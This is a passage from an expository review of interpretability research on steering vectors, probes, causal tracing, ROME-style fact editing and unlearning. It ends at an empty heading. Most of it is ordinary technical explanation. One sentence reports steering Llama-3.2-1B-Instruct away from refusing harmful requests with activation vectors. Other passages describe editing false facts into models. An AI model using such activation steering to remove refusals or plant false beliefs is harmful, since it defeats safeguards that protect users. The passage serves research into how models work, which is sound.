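Noise cancelling can't explain this failure, because a difference in means is a pattern, not a filter. More likely, the vector contrasts questions about invented things with questions about real things, rather than refusals with answers. This model usually makes something up when asked about an invented thing, so pushing it further into the "invented" state needn't make it refuse.

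Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. They built both from the model's output matrix, which holds one vector for each token. Adding a token's vector to the final activation raises that token's score. The refusal direction was the average vector for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The detection direction was the average for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. The cosine between the difference-in-means vector and the refusal direction was −0.06. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02.

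In four models from three families, the cosine between the token-based directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Galeone and colleagues take this small but consistent positive value as a robust signature of the gap, but the word lists alone could produce it. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the token vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The researchers used the same lists for every model, which may explain why the models agree. The two directions are still far from aligned, but we can conclude little from the exact cosine.

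The token-based detection direction was also somewhat useful for steering. At a strength of 15, it reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

Galeone and colleagues report that the cosine doesn't predict which behaviours are easy to steer, though they had hoped it might. Their easy case was Gemma's habit of putting JSON inside code fences. Subtracting the vector for a fence from the vector for an opening brace gives a direction that detects this habit and, when added, removes it completely. But a difference-in-means vector for the same habit is nearly perpendicular to that direction. Deriving the detector from activations therefore gave a cosine near chance for both the easy behaviour and the hard one. The models' behaviour didn't follow the cosine either, since Llama 3.2-1B has a similar value (0.20) but refused all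 the questions about invented things. There is also no single detection direction to measure from, since two nearly perfect detectors for invented things had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

The two behaviours did differ in how well the steering direction also worked for detection. The formatting direction had an AUC of about 1, while the refusal direction had an AUC of only about 0.7 at telling invented things from real ones.

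As a partial remedy, they rotated the detection direction 15° towards refusal before steering with it. On subtler inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusals rose from 13% to 60%, with one mistaken refusal among 55 real questions. This is good control, but it isn't clear that the rotation helped, because the comparison was with no steering. In a preliminary test on 20 invented things, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

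Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a difference in means. They gave three models factual questions with the option of answering "I don't know", and steered along a vector derived from whether a model had produced any correct answer in six attempts. "I don't know" became 18–44 percentage points more common where a model had wavered between wrong answers, but only 2–5 points more common where it had kept repeating the same one. Steering towards "unknown" seems to work mainly when a model is already unsure what to say.

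### Losses on paper

Gamblers who are losing tend to take more risks while the loss is unsettled ("on paper") and fewer once it is settled ("realised"). Economists call this the realisation effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Ciarán Walsh and Emilio Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and realised outcomes, and whether its bets depend on it.

One study computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one version in which the outcome was still open and one in which it was settled. On another 756 pairs, the settled version scored higher along this vector 91.1% of the time. The figure was 80.6% for pairs that asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment.

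The steering experiment used 648 of these betting and investment prompts. The model had to name a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5, while the researchers added the vector at the last token with strengths from −50 to +150. The median change was zero for both answers at every strength, but the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs for both negative and positive strengths.

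The null result for bets could mean that the model represents whether a loss is settled but doesn't use this when it bets. It could also mean that the steering was too weak to change how the model interpreted the situation. To check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper. It chose "realised" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at a strength of +100 and 12.0% at −100. The vector barely changed even this most direct judgement, so the null result for bets is much less informative.

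Walsh and Barkett doubt that the push was too weak, because they would expect even a weak push to produce some reversal when they changed its sign. But a push too weak to show an effect in one direction could easily be too weak in the other. Their data from the unsteered model are better evidence. Within matched pairs, the change in the readout had almost no correlation with the change in the wager (0.07) or in the level of risk (0.001). This suggests the bets don't depend on the signal, though deleting the signal would be a more direct test. The steering result also covers only one model, one layer and one token position, and Walsh and Barkett suggest trying others.

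### When reading and steering are linked

The directions for measuring and changing a concept can differ and still have a precise relationship. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked this out for the last step of a language model, where it turns an activation into word probabilities. Call the final activation λ (no relation to the dial above) and the output vector for a word γ(word). The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(word)), so for any two words

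log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Suppose that for every pair of words like king and queen or man and woman, subtracting the male word's vector from the female word's gives the same direction, g. Then g is a readout, because λ·g measures how strongly the model leans towards the female word, up to a scale factor that depends on the pair.

To steer, we add a multiple of some vector u to λ. The log ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" changes by that multiple of u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so u needs a positive dot product with g. It should also have a dot product of zero with the directions for concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. Otherwise, adding u to turn "king" into "queen" might also turn it into "King". The vector g itself may not meet this requirement, and in general u and g are different vectors.

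Park and colleagues prove that the two become one if we measure angles with a different inner product (a generalised dot product) that makes independent concepts perpendicular. With some further assumptions and one free choice, this leads to a simple formula:

u = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. As with filters and patterns, a covariance matrix converts one direction into the other.

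In tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The vector also raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king".

The conditions are quite restrictive. The concept has to be visible in the next word, and the model needs enough independent concepts to span the whole space. The readout has to come from words that differ only in the concept, a condition that ordinary probes often violate. For example, a probe for informality violates it if it learns to detect smileys. Park and colleagues also say they do not address intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. Their result therefore does not justify reusing an ordinary probe as a steering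 vector, though *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify tools such as probes and steering vectors.

The same mathematics casts doubt on angles as a measure of the gap. If we stretch or skew all the output vectors with an invertible matrix and adjust the activations to compensate, every word's probability stays the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't single out one set of angles. The cosine between Galeone and colleagues' detection and refusal directions measures such an angle, which may be one reason it did not predict what steering would do.

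### Features that respond and features that produce

A sparse autoencoder has separate directions for reading and writing each feature. Its encoder computes how active the feature is, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Steering with a feature often fails even though it uses the decoder's direction, which should avoid the problem with filters.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) traces many of the failures to how researchers choose features. Researchers usually look at which texts activate a feature, which shows what it responds to but not what it makes the model write. Arad and colleagues scored the two separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most when multiplied by the output matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on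 tokens from this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became.

The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third, while features in the middle tended to score low on both. One feature from layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a girl in the crowd, "her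 hair a mess, but her hair was hers". The feature's input score was 0, so a search for features active on the word "hair" would not have found it.

Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that scores detection and steering separately. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the results published in the AxBench paper, but their own rerun without feature selection already scored higher than those results. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead scored above 1.07. Computing the output score is itself a small steering experiment, so this method finds features that steer well largely by trying them out. This is a sensible way to get control, and it doesn't require explaining what the features normally do.

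Timing also matters, because a model that reasons step by step before answering may settle on a behaviour long before it appears in the text. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. They cut each response off after every sentence, had the model complete it ten times from that point, and recorded how often the behaviour occurred. In one example, the model complied with the request 70% of the time when the response opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

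Probes trained on activations from the whole response predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64–91% accuracy. Probes trained only on the final answer, where the behaviour is already present in the text, did clearly worse early in the reasoning but caught up by the end. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent a behaviour they are heading towards differently from one that has already happened. However, the probes trained only on answers may do badly on any activations from the middle of the reasoning, because those activations are unlike their training data.

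Kortukov and colleagues then used the predictive probes to guide the models. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the probe picked the one that made the behaviour most or least likely. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the rate of choosing short-term rewards from 46% to 89%, or lowered it to 5%. The method damaged the text much less than difference-in-means steering did, although difference-in-means steering often had a stronger effect on behaviour in two of the four models. But picking sentences doesn't alter any activations, so it is not control in the sense used here. They call the predictive features a more natural target for intervention, but they did not test adding the predictive direction to the activations.

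## Knowing where a fact is stored and knowing where to edit it

Experiments since 2023 have given little support to two inferences about editing language models. The first, which many researchers have made, is that the place where a model stores a fact is the right place to change it. If some layer holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, for example, that layer seems the obvious place to write that it is in Paris. The second is that a successful edit is evidence that researchers have found where the fact is stored. Some kinds of knowledge about a model's internals do, however, help people change it.

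### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their localisation method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The researcher runs the model three times:

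1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one clean activation, at one layer and one token. The model computes everything after that as usual.

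The measure of interest is the recovery:

recovery = P("Seattle" with noise and one restored activation) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Repeating the restored run for every layer and token shows which activations can bring the fact back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the recovery at that token came from MLP outputs, and little came from attention outputs.

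Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new one

To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The last step of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a matrix, W. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the "key" k identifies the subject and the "value" Wk contains the information retrieved about it.

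To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs the subject's key, k\*. It runs the model on the name after various short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The second condition is there so that the Space Needle stays a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

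new W = W + u (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with u = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

C records how the numbers in ordinary keys vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by u times the dot product of C⁻¹k\* and k. The factor C⁻¹ keeps this product small for ordinary keys. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column times a single row.

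Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to edit into a model. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. In one test, they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

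Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Fact by fact

That match held for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, had worked well in layers 4–9 of this model. But for many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, an edit at layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

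The researchers scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before).

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

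These percentages are less striking than they seem because ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variance must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves very little for tracing to explain. Reworded prompts are a better test because their scores vary more. On those prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Tracing was also uninformative for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, for a second dataset, and for GPT-2 XL. Finding the important layers by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them did not change the result.

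Inserting a false fact may be too unlike causal tracing, so Hase and colleagues devised four other editing problems. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of one layer or five. Their example prompt is about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

| Editing problem | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
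| Error Injection (the original) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when the name was noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the name is noisy | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it copies the conditions of causal tracing almost exactly. Even there, in the case where tracing added 3.2 points, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance. Always picking an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than following the trace.

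Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing success shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override information in other layers. For example, a strong enough edit towards Paris at layer 6 could outweigh whatever layers 16–20 add to the residual stream in favour of Seattle.

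This is close to the conjecture Meng and colleagues made about the middle layers, except that the edits also worked well outside those layers. Hase and colleagues did not test their own explanation, and it surprised them because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

Causal tracing still helped with choosing which token to edit, though not which layer to edit for a particular fact. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may differ.

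### Using an edit to confirm a location

In many studies, researchers pick out a component, edit it, see the expected change and conclude that they have found where the behaviour comes from. Hase and colleagues point out that this does not show that the component was necessary, or that editing it works better than editing something else.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example in which the evidence looks strong and then disappears. Wang and Veitch repeated an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on making a model more truthful. The model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. Wang and Veitch trained a probe for truthfulness on each head and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Answers scored higher on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness when they added difference-in-means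 vectors at these heads than when they did so at 16 random heads. They repeated the random choice 16 times, and the gap was far too large to be chance.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference-in-means vectors with the best edits they could find by training. The chosen heads now did about as well as all 1,024 heads together, but so did the random ones. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were just as effective on their own, and none of the five had a very accurate probe. They conclude that a successful local edit, by itself, is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

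However, their edits were not entirely local. Each edit wrote only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the output of every head in the same layer. The single-head result is less surprising given that an edit at one head could use information from the others.

Researchers who use editing to confirm a location should therefore also edit other locations, and optimise those edits just as carefully. If edits at random locations work equally well, the experiment shows that the behaviour can be controlled, but not where it originates. The first comparison in this study included random heads but was still misleading, because difference-in-means vectors happened to work well on the heads that the probes had selected.

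### Knowing which step to change

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied to Hase and colleagues that some kinds of localisation do help with editing. Their work on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, drew on earlier research that divided a model's recall of an athlete's sport into steps. Some MLPs look up the sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract it and turn it into the next word. Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing, which measure only effects on the final answer, tend to select the components that extract the sport.

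They set out to find the lookup step in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For sports, they trained probes at every layer and selected the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Facts in CounterFact have too many possible answers for probing, so they worked backwards. They first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that influence it most through those components. In each case they fine-tuned only the selected parts of the model and gave the main localisation methods the same number of trainable parameters.

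In the main experiment, the researchers taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then asked about them in a multiple-choice format not used in training. Only the edits to the lookup step carried over to a useful degree, beating the other edits by more than 40% in accuracy. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup step.

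The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers changed the sport of every player in one sport (basketball, baseball or football) to golf, most localisations performed about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the selected athletes, because in the other tasks the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that methods like causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, but they measured success more strictly. Almost any layer will do if the aim is for GPT-J to say "Sweden" in reply to a given prompt, but location matters when the change has to survive a new question format or some retraining. Knowing the role a component plays in recall did help, since changing the lookup affects every later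 step that uses its result.

### When researchers choose the location themselves

In an ordinary model, nobody can check a localisation method against the truth. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing in advance which weights would store the information. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. The researchers then used unlearning methods to make the models forget some of the groups, and checked whether each method had changed the weights assigned to those groups.

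In the smaller model, the existing methods' edits matched the true storage locations little better than chance. AlphaEdit (a descendant of ROME), MemFlex (which also localises first) and SimNPO (which doesn't) had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, while a method given the true locations scored about 0.915. After this method removed email addresses from the smaller model, 1.6% of the tokens still matched the originals, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, 36.8% for MemFlex and 63.2% for AlphaEdit. It also left the other people's details intact, and further training brought back fewer of the addresses.

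So knowing exactly which weights to change can help a great deal, but it wasn't always necessary. SimNPO removed phone numbers from the smaller model more completely than the method given the true locations, and its removal of numerical details held up equally well under further training. The methods also used different training objectives, so location may not explain all of the difference in their results. Boglioni and colleagues add that ordinary models may not store a memory in one place.

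Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also chose where a model would store some synthetic facts, and found that even near-perfect localisation could be useless for choosing an edit. Their localisation score identified the storage place with an AUC of 0.981, but updating that place was the better choice for only 17 of 36 facts. Updating a small set of added matrices, the standard LoRA technique, was the better choice for 35. Always choosing LoRA, without knowing where any fact was stored, would have worked far better than always updating the storage place. The same was true of the fixed choice of layer in GPT-J.

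Qian and colleagues propose ranking groups of weights by what the planned update would do there:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / predicted change in neutral behaviour.

They calculate each prediction from gradients, which show how a small change to the weights would affect the model's performance. On two unlearning objectives, this approach did better than ten other ways of selecting weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, though sometimes only barely. The version tested also reconsidered its selection late in training when a short trial suggested it would help. On a third objective, several methods that never reconsidered their selection still did better.

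The best place to edit also depends on how one edits. The groups of weights that the score selected for the first two objectives shared only about a quarter of their members. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds that the important components can change as training alters the model, so a map made before the edit can go out of date.

Knowing how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the rest of what a model knows may also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented different knowledge more separately forgot the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest. Knowing the overlap can therefore help someone predict how much damage an edit will do, though it doesn't show where to make the edit.

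### Predicting where a steering vector will work

Predicting what a change will do has also proved useful for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a measure called A_lin, which requires no training. It uses the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. A_lin is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is then the right answer.

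Billa wrote prompts for 25 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and ancient or modern. One concept could not be tested. For the other 24, Billa added a difference-in-means vector and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. In Gemma-2-2B, the continent concept had a peak A_lin of 0.41, and steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 19.8 percentage points. For ancient or modern, both figures were zero. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's peak A_lin and its largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

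A_lin also helped to predict which layer to steer. In five broader groups of prompts, including arithmetic and geography, it was zero throughout the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect. In a separate demonstration, steering London prompts towards Paris did nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

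Trained probes could not replace A_lin for choosing which layer to steer. They classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but for sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target answer by 0.4 points, compared with 35 points at the layer with the highest A_lin. It is more useful to know how the model's output step would turn the activation into word scores. If the later layers pass the added vector on more or less unchanged, steering works when that vector raises the output step's score for the intended word.

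Some of the correlation is trivial, since concepts with an A_lin of zero hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. There were also exceptions, such as "odd or even", which had a moderate A_lin of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B but barely responded because its vector did not point towards the word "odd". In a comparison of concepts with different numbers of answers and styles of prompt, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance.

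A_lin was only slightly better for choosing a layer than the much simpler rule of always steering at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, which worked equally well for three of the five broader groups and slightly worse for the other two. That rule probably holds only for one-word answers, which the model determines in its later layers. When Billa steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from refusing harmful requests, vectors already worked from the middle layer onwards. To choose a layer there, Billa had to replace A_lin with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

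## Why steering can work without an account of the mechanism

A measure like A_lin can shorten the search for a good place to steer, but a researcher can also just try many vectors, layers and strengths and keep the best. This often works, even though, as Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, point out, the field has lacked an explanation of how a steering vector produces its effect. The argument that control does not need such an explanation has four premises:

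1. Steering needs only a vector with a measurable average effect on the behaviour.
2. Contrasting examples supply candidate vectors without any theory of the model.
3. Researchers can choose the layer and the strength by looking at the output.
4. Many different vectors have nearly the same effect, so finding one is easy.

The first three points are enough to show that someone can steer a model without knowing the mechanism. The fourth is supposed to explain why this succeeds so often, but it needs the most correction.

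### Vectors trained on reward alone

The first premise is close to the definition of steering. For an extreme case, consider vectors that came from no theory and no contrasting examples. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added one trainable vector after each layer. The model attempted maths problems, a program checked the final answers, and training adjusted the vectors to make correct answers more likely. Average accuracy on six sets of maths problems rose from 14.3% to 42.9%. Training all the model's weights in the same way gave 43.8%. (Some of the gain was cheap. The unmodified model scores 24.8% if it always picks the most probable token instead of sampling.)

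The researchers studied how such vectors work only afterwards. A single vector at the last layer, trained on its own, achieved about half the gain of full training. When they multiplied it by the model's output matrix, the token it favoured most was "To", and its main effect was to make solutions start with that word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. It would have been wrong to infer from the vector's success that it captured the model's mathematical reasoning.

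In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and helped much less. Middle-layer vectors often work better than last-layer ones, but Sinii and colleagues have not yet determined how.

### Candidates without a theory

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares five standard methods for turning example texts into a vector. They include a plain average of the activations on examples of the behaviour, the difference in means, and sparse autoencoder features that are consistently active on the examples. For replies full of emoji, an example can simply be a request to answer "in an emoji-heavy style". The researcher has to recognise the behaviour in a text but doesn't need to know which parts of the model produce it.

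These recipes produce candidates, some of which fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links unreliable steering to pairs of examples whose differences point in different directions. If half the pairs differ by (1, 0) and the other half by (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which isn't the right change for any pair. A wide separation between the two groups of examples doesn't guarantee success either. Across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), separation explained only 0.2% of the variance in how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. So the second premise holds only if the researcher tests the candidates.

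Sparse autoencoders whose features are easier to interpret are only somewhat more likely to be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three models. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering success was 0.30, which means that if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time.

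They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token, regardless of what the feature was about. This improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the method of Arad and colleagues, which also selected features by their effect on the output. Among features chosen by the new method, interpretability no longer correlated with steering success.

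This is good evidence that a readable label adds little once someone has measured a feature's effect. It is weaker evidence about understanding in general, because the interpretability score only covers which texts activate a feature. A true account of what the later layers do with the feature might be much more useful.

### Choosing by results

For each recipe, *Where Steering Signals Come From* tries a grid of settings for which layer to take activations from, which layer to add the vector to, and how strongly to add it, then reports the best accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' study of refusal, the best difference-in-means vector came from a different layer and token position in each of three models. Such settings would be hard to guess in advance, but a search can find them.

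When a setting is chosen by trying many, the best one looks better than it is. If 200 settings all have no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best will still seem to improve the result by about 5.5 points. Choosing the setting on some prompts and measuring its effect on others avoids this problem. For each feature, Wang and colleagues used five instructions to choose among six strengths and another five to score the result. Five is very few for judging any one feature, but they averaged over many features.

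With that precaution, the third premise is sound. Like the gardener's rule for water and fertiliser, the researcher's setting is reliable near the conditions in which it was tested. The search gives no reason to expect it to work on very different prompts, and sometimes it doesn't.

### Why different vectors can have the same effect

The fourth premise has a short derivation. Let h be the activation at the steered layer and o the output. The output could be the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, or a single number such as a politeness score. For a small push,

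o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each number of h. It has one row for each output and one column for each number. Now take a vector v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v and v + v₀ act alike. So do v + 2v₀ and v − 5v₀, as long as the push stays small enough for the approximation. The vectors that J turns into zero make up its null space. If the activation has d numbers and J has r independent rows, the null space has d − r dimensions.

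Suppose an activation has three numbers and the output is politeness. The first number makes the model hedge, the second makes it use titles such as "Dr", and the third affects only the length of the reply. When the model is writing a letter, hedging and titles both count towards politeness, so J = (1, 1, 0). Adding either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) raises politeness by 1, so we can't distinguish these two vectors by measuring politeness in letters, even though they are perpendicular. Their difference, (−1, 1, 0), is in the null space, and so is (0, 0, 1). Any vector whose first two numbers add up to 1 raises politeness by the same amount.

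Now the model has to write a text message, where nobody uses titles. Only hedging counts, so J = (1, 0, 0), and some of the vectors separate:

| Vector | Change in politeness, letter | Change in politeness, text message |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (−4, 5, 0) | 1 | −4 |
| (1, 0, 7) | 1 | 1 |

J differs between the two inputs because the later layers are not linear, so the effect of adding a vector depends on the rest of the activation. A researcher who tested these vectors only on letters would have no reason to prefer one to another, and could choose the one that makes text messages ruder. Vectors that have the same effect on the tested prompts may therefore have different effects on new ones. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, all four vectors are in one equivalence class until the text message separates them, as the magnet separates the iron filings.

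The first and last vectors still match on both inputs. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to measure something besides politeness, such as reply length. Vectors that produce a behaviour equally well can have very different side effects.

### Testing it in real models

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the null-space argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and support it with experiments. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email about the quarter's results and one for a text to a friend about the same results. From these pairs they computed two vectors, the difference in means and the first principal component (the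 direction along which the activations varied most). They then used ready-made classifiers to score the steered text for the trait.

The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. In all ten combinations of model and trait, the average scores the vectors produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector, so steering alone does not show that a vector represents a concept. They add that this does not count against steering as a method of control.

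However, two vectors that both do almost nothing would also pass this test. Vectors that raise formality by 1.5 and 1.3 standard deviations are nearly interchangeable, but if they raise it by 0.2 and 0, the gap is the same and one of them is useless. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot trait scores for the difference in means at strengths from 0 to 3. But they give no figures for how large these shifts are compared with no steering, and the plots leave out the principal components.

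The geometry gives some reason to doubt that both vectors had a large effect. In the most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the principal component and the difference in means have a cosine of −0.54, an angle of about 123°. If steering is roughly linear, one direction raises the average sentiment score most, and two vectors that far apart cannot both be within 61° of it. At least one of them must then have less than half the effect of the best vector of the same length. A principal component also has no natural sign, because its reverse captures exactly as much variation. If this one raised sentiment as much as the difference in means did, its reverse should lower sentiment, even though the reverse is closer to the difference in means (a cosine of +0.54). It seems more likely that neither vector had much effect.

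The other cosines suggest that the two recipes produced related vectors. Even the smallest, 0.08 in absolute value, is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random vectors in these models.

### Adding a random vector

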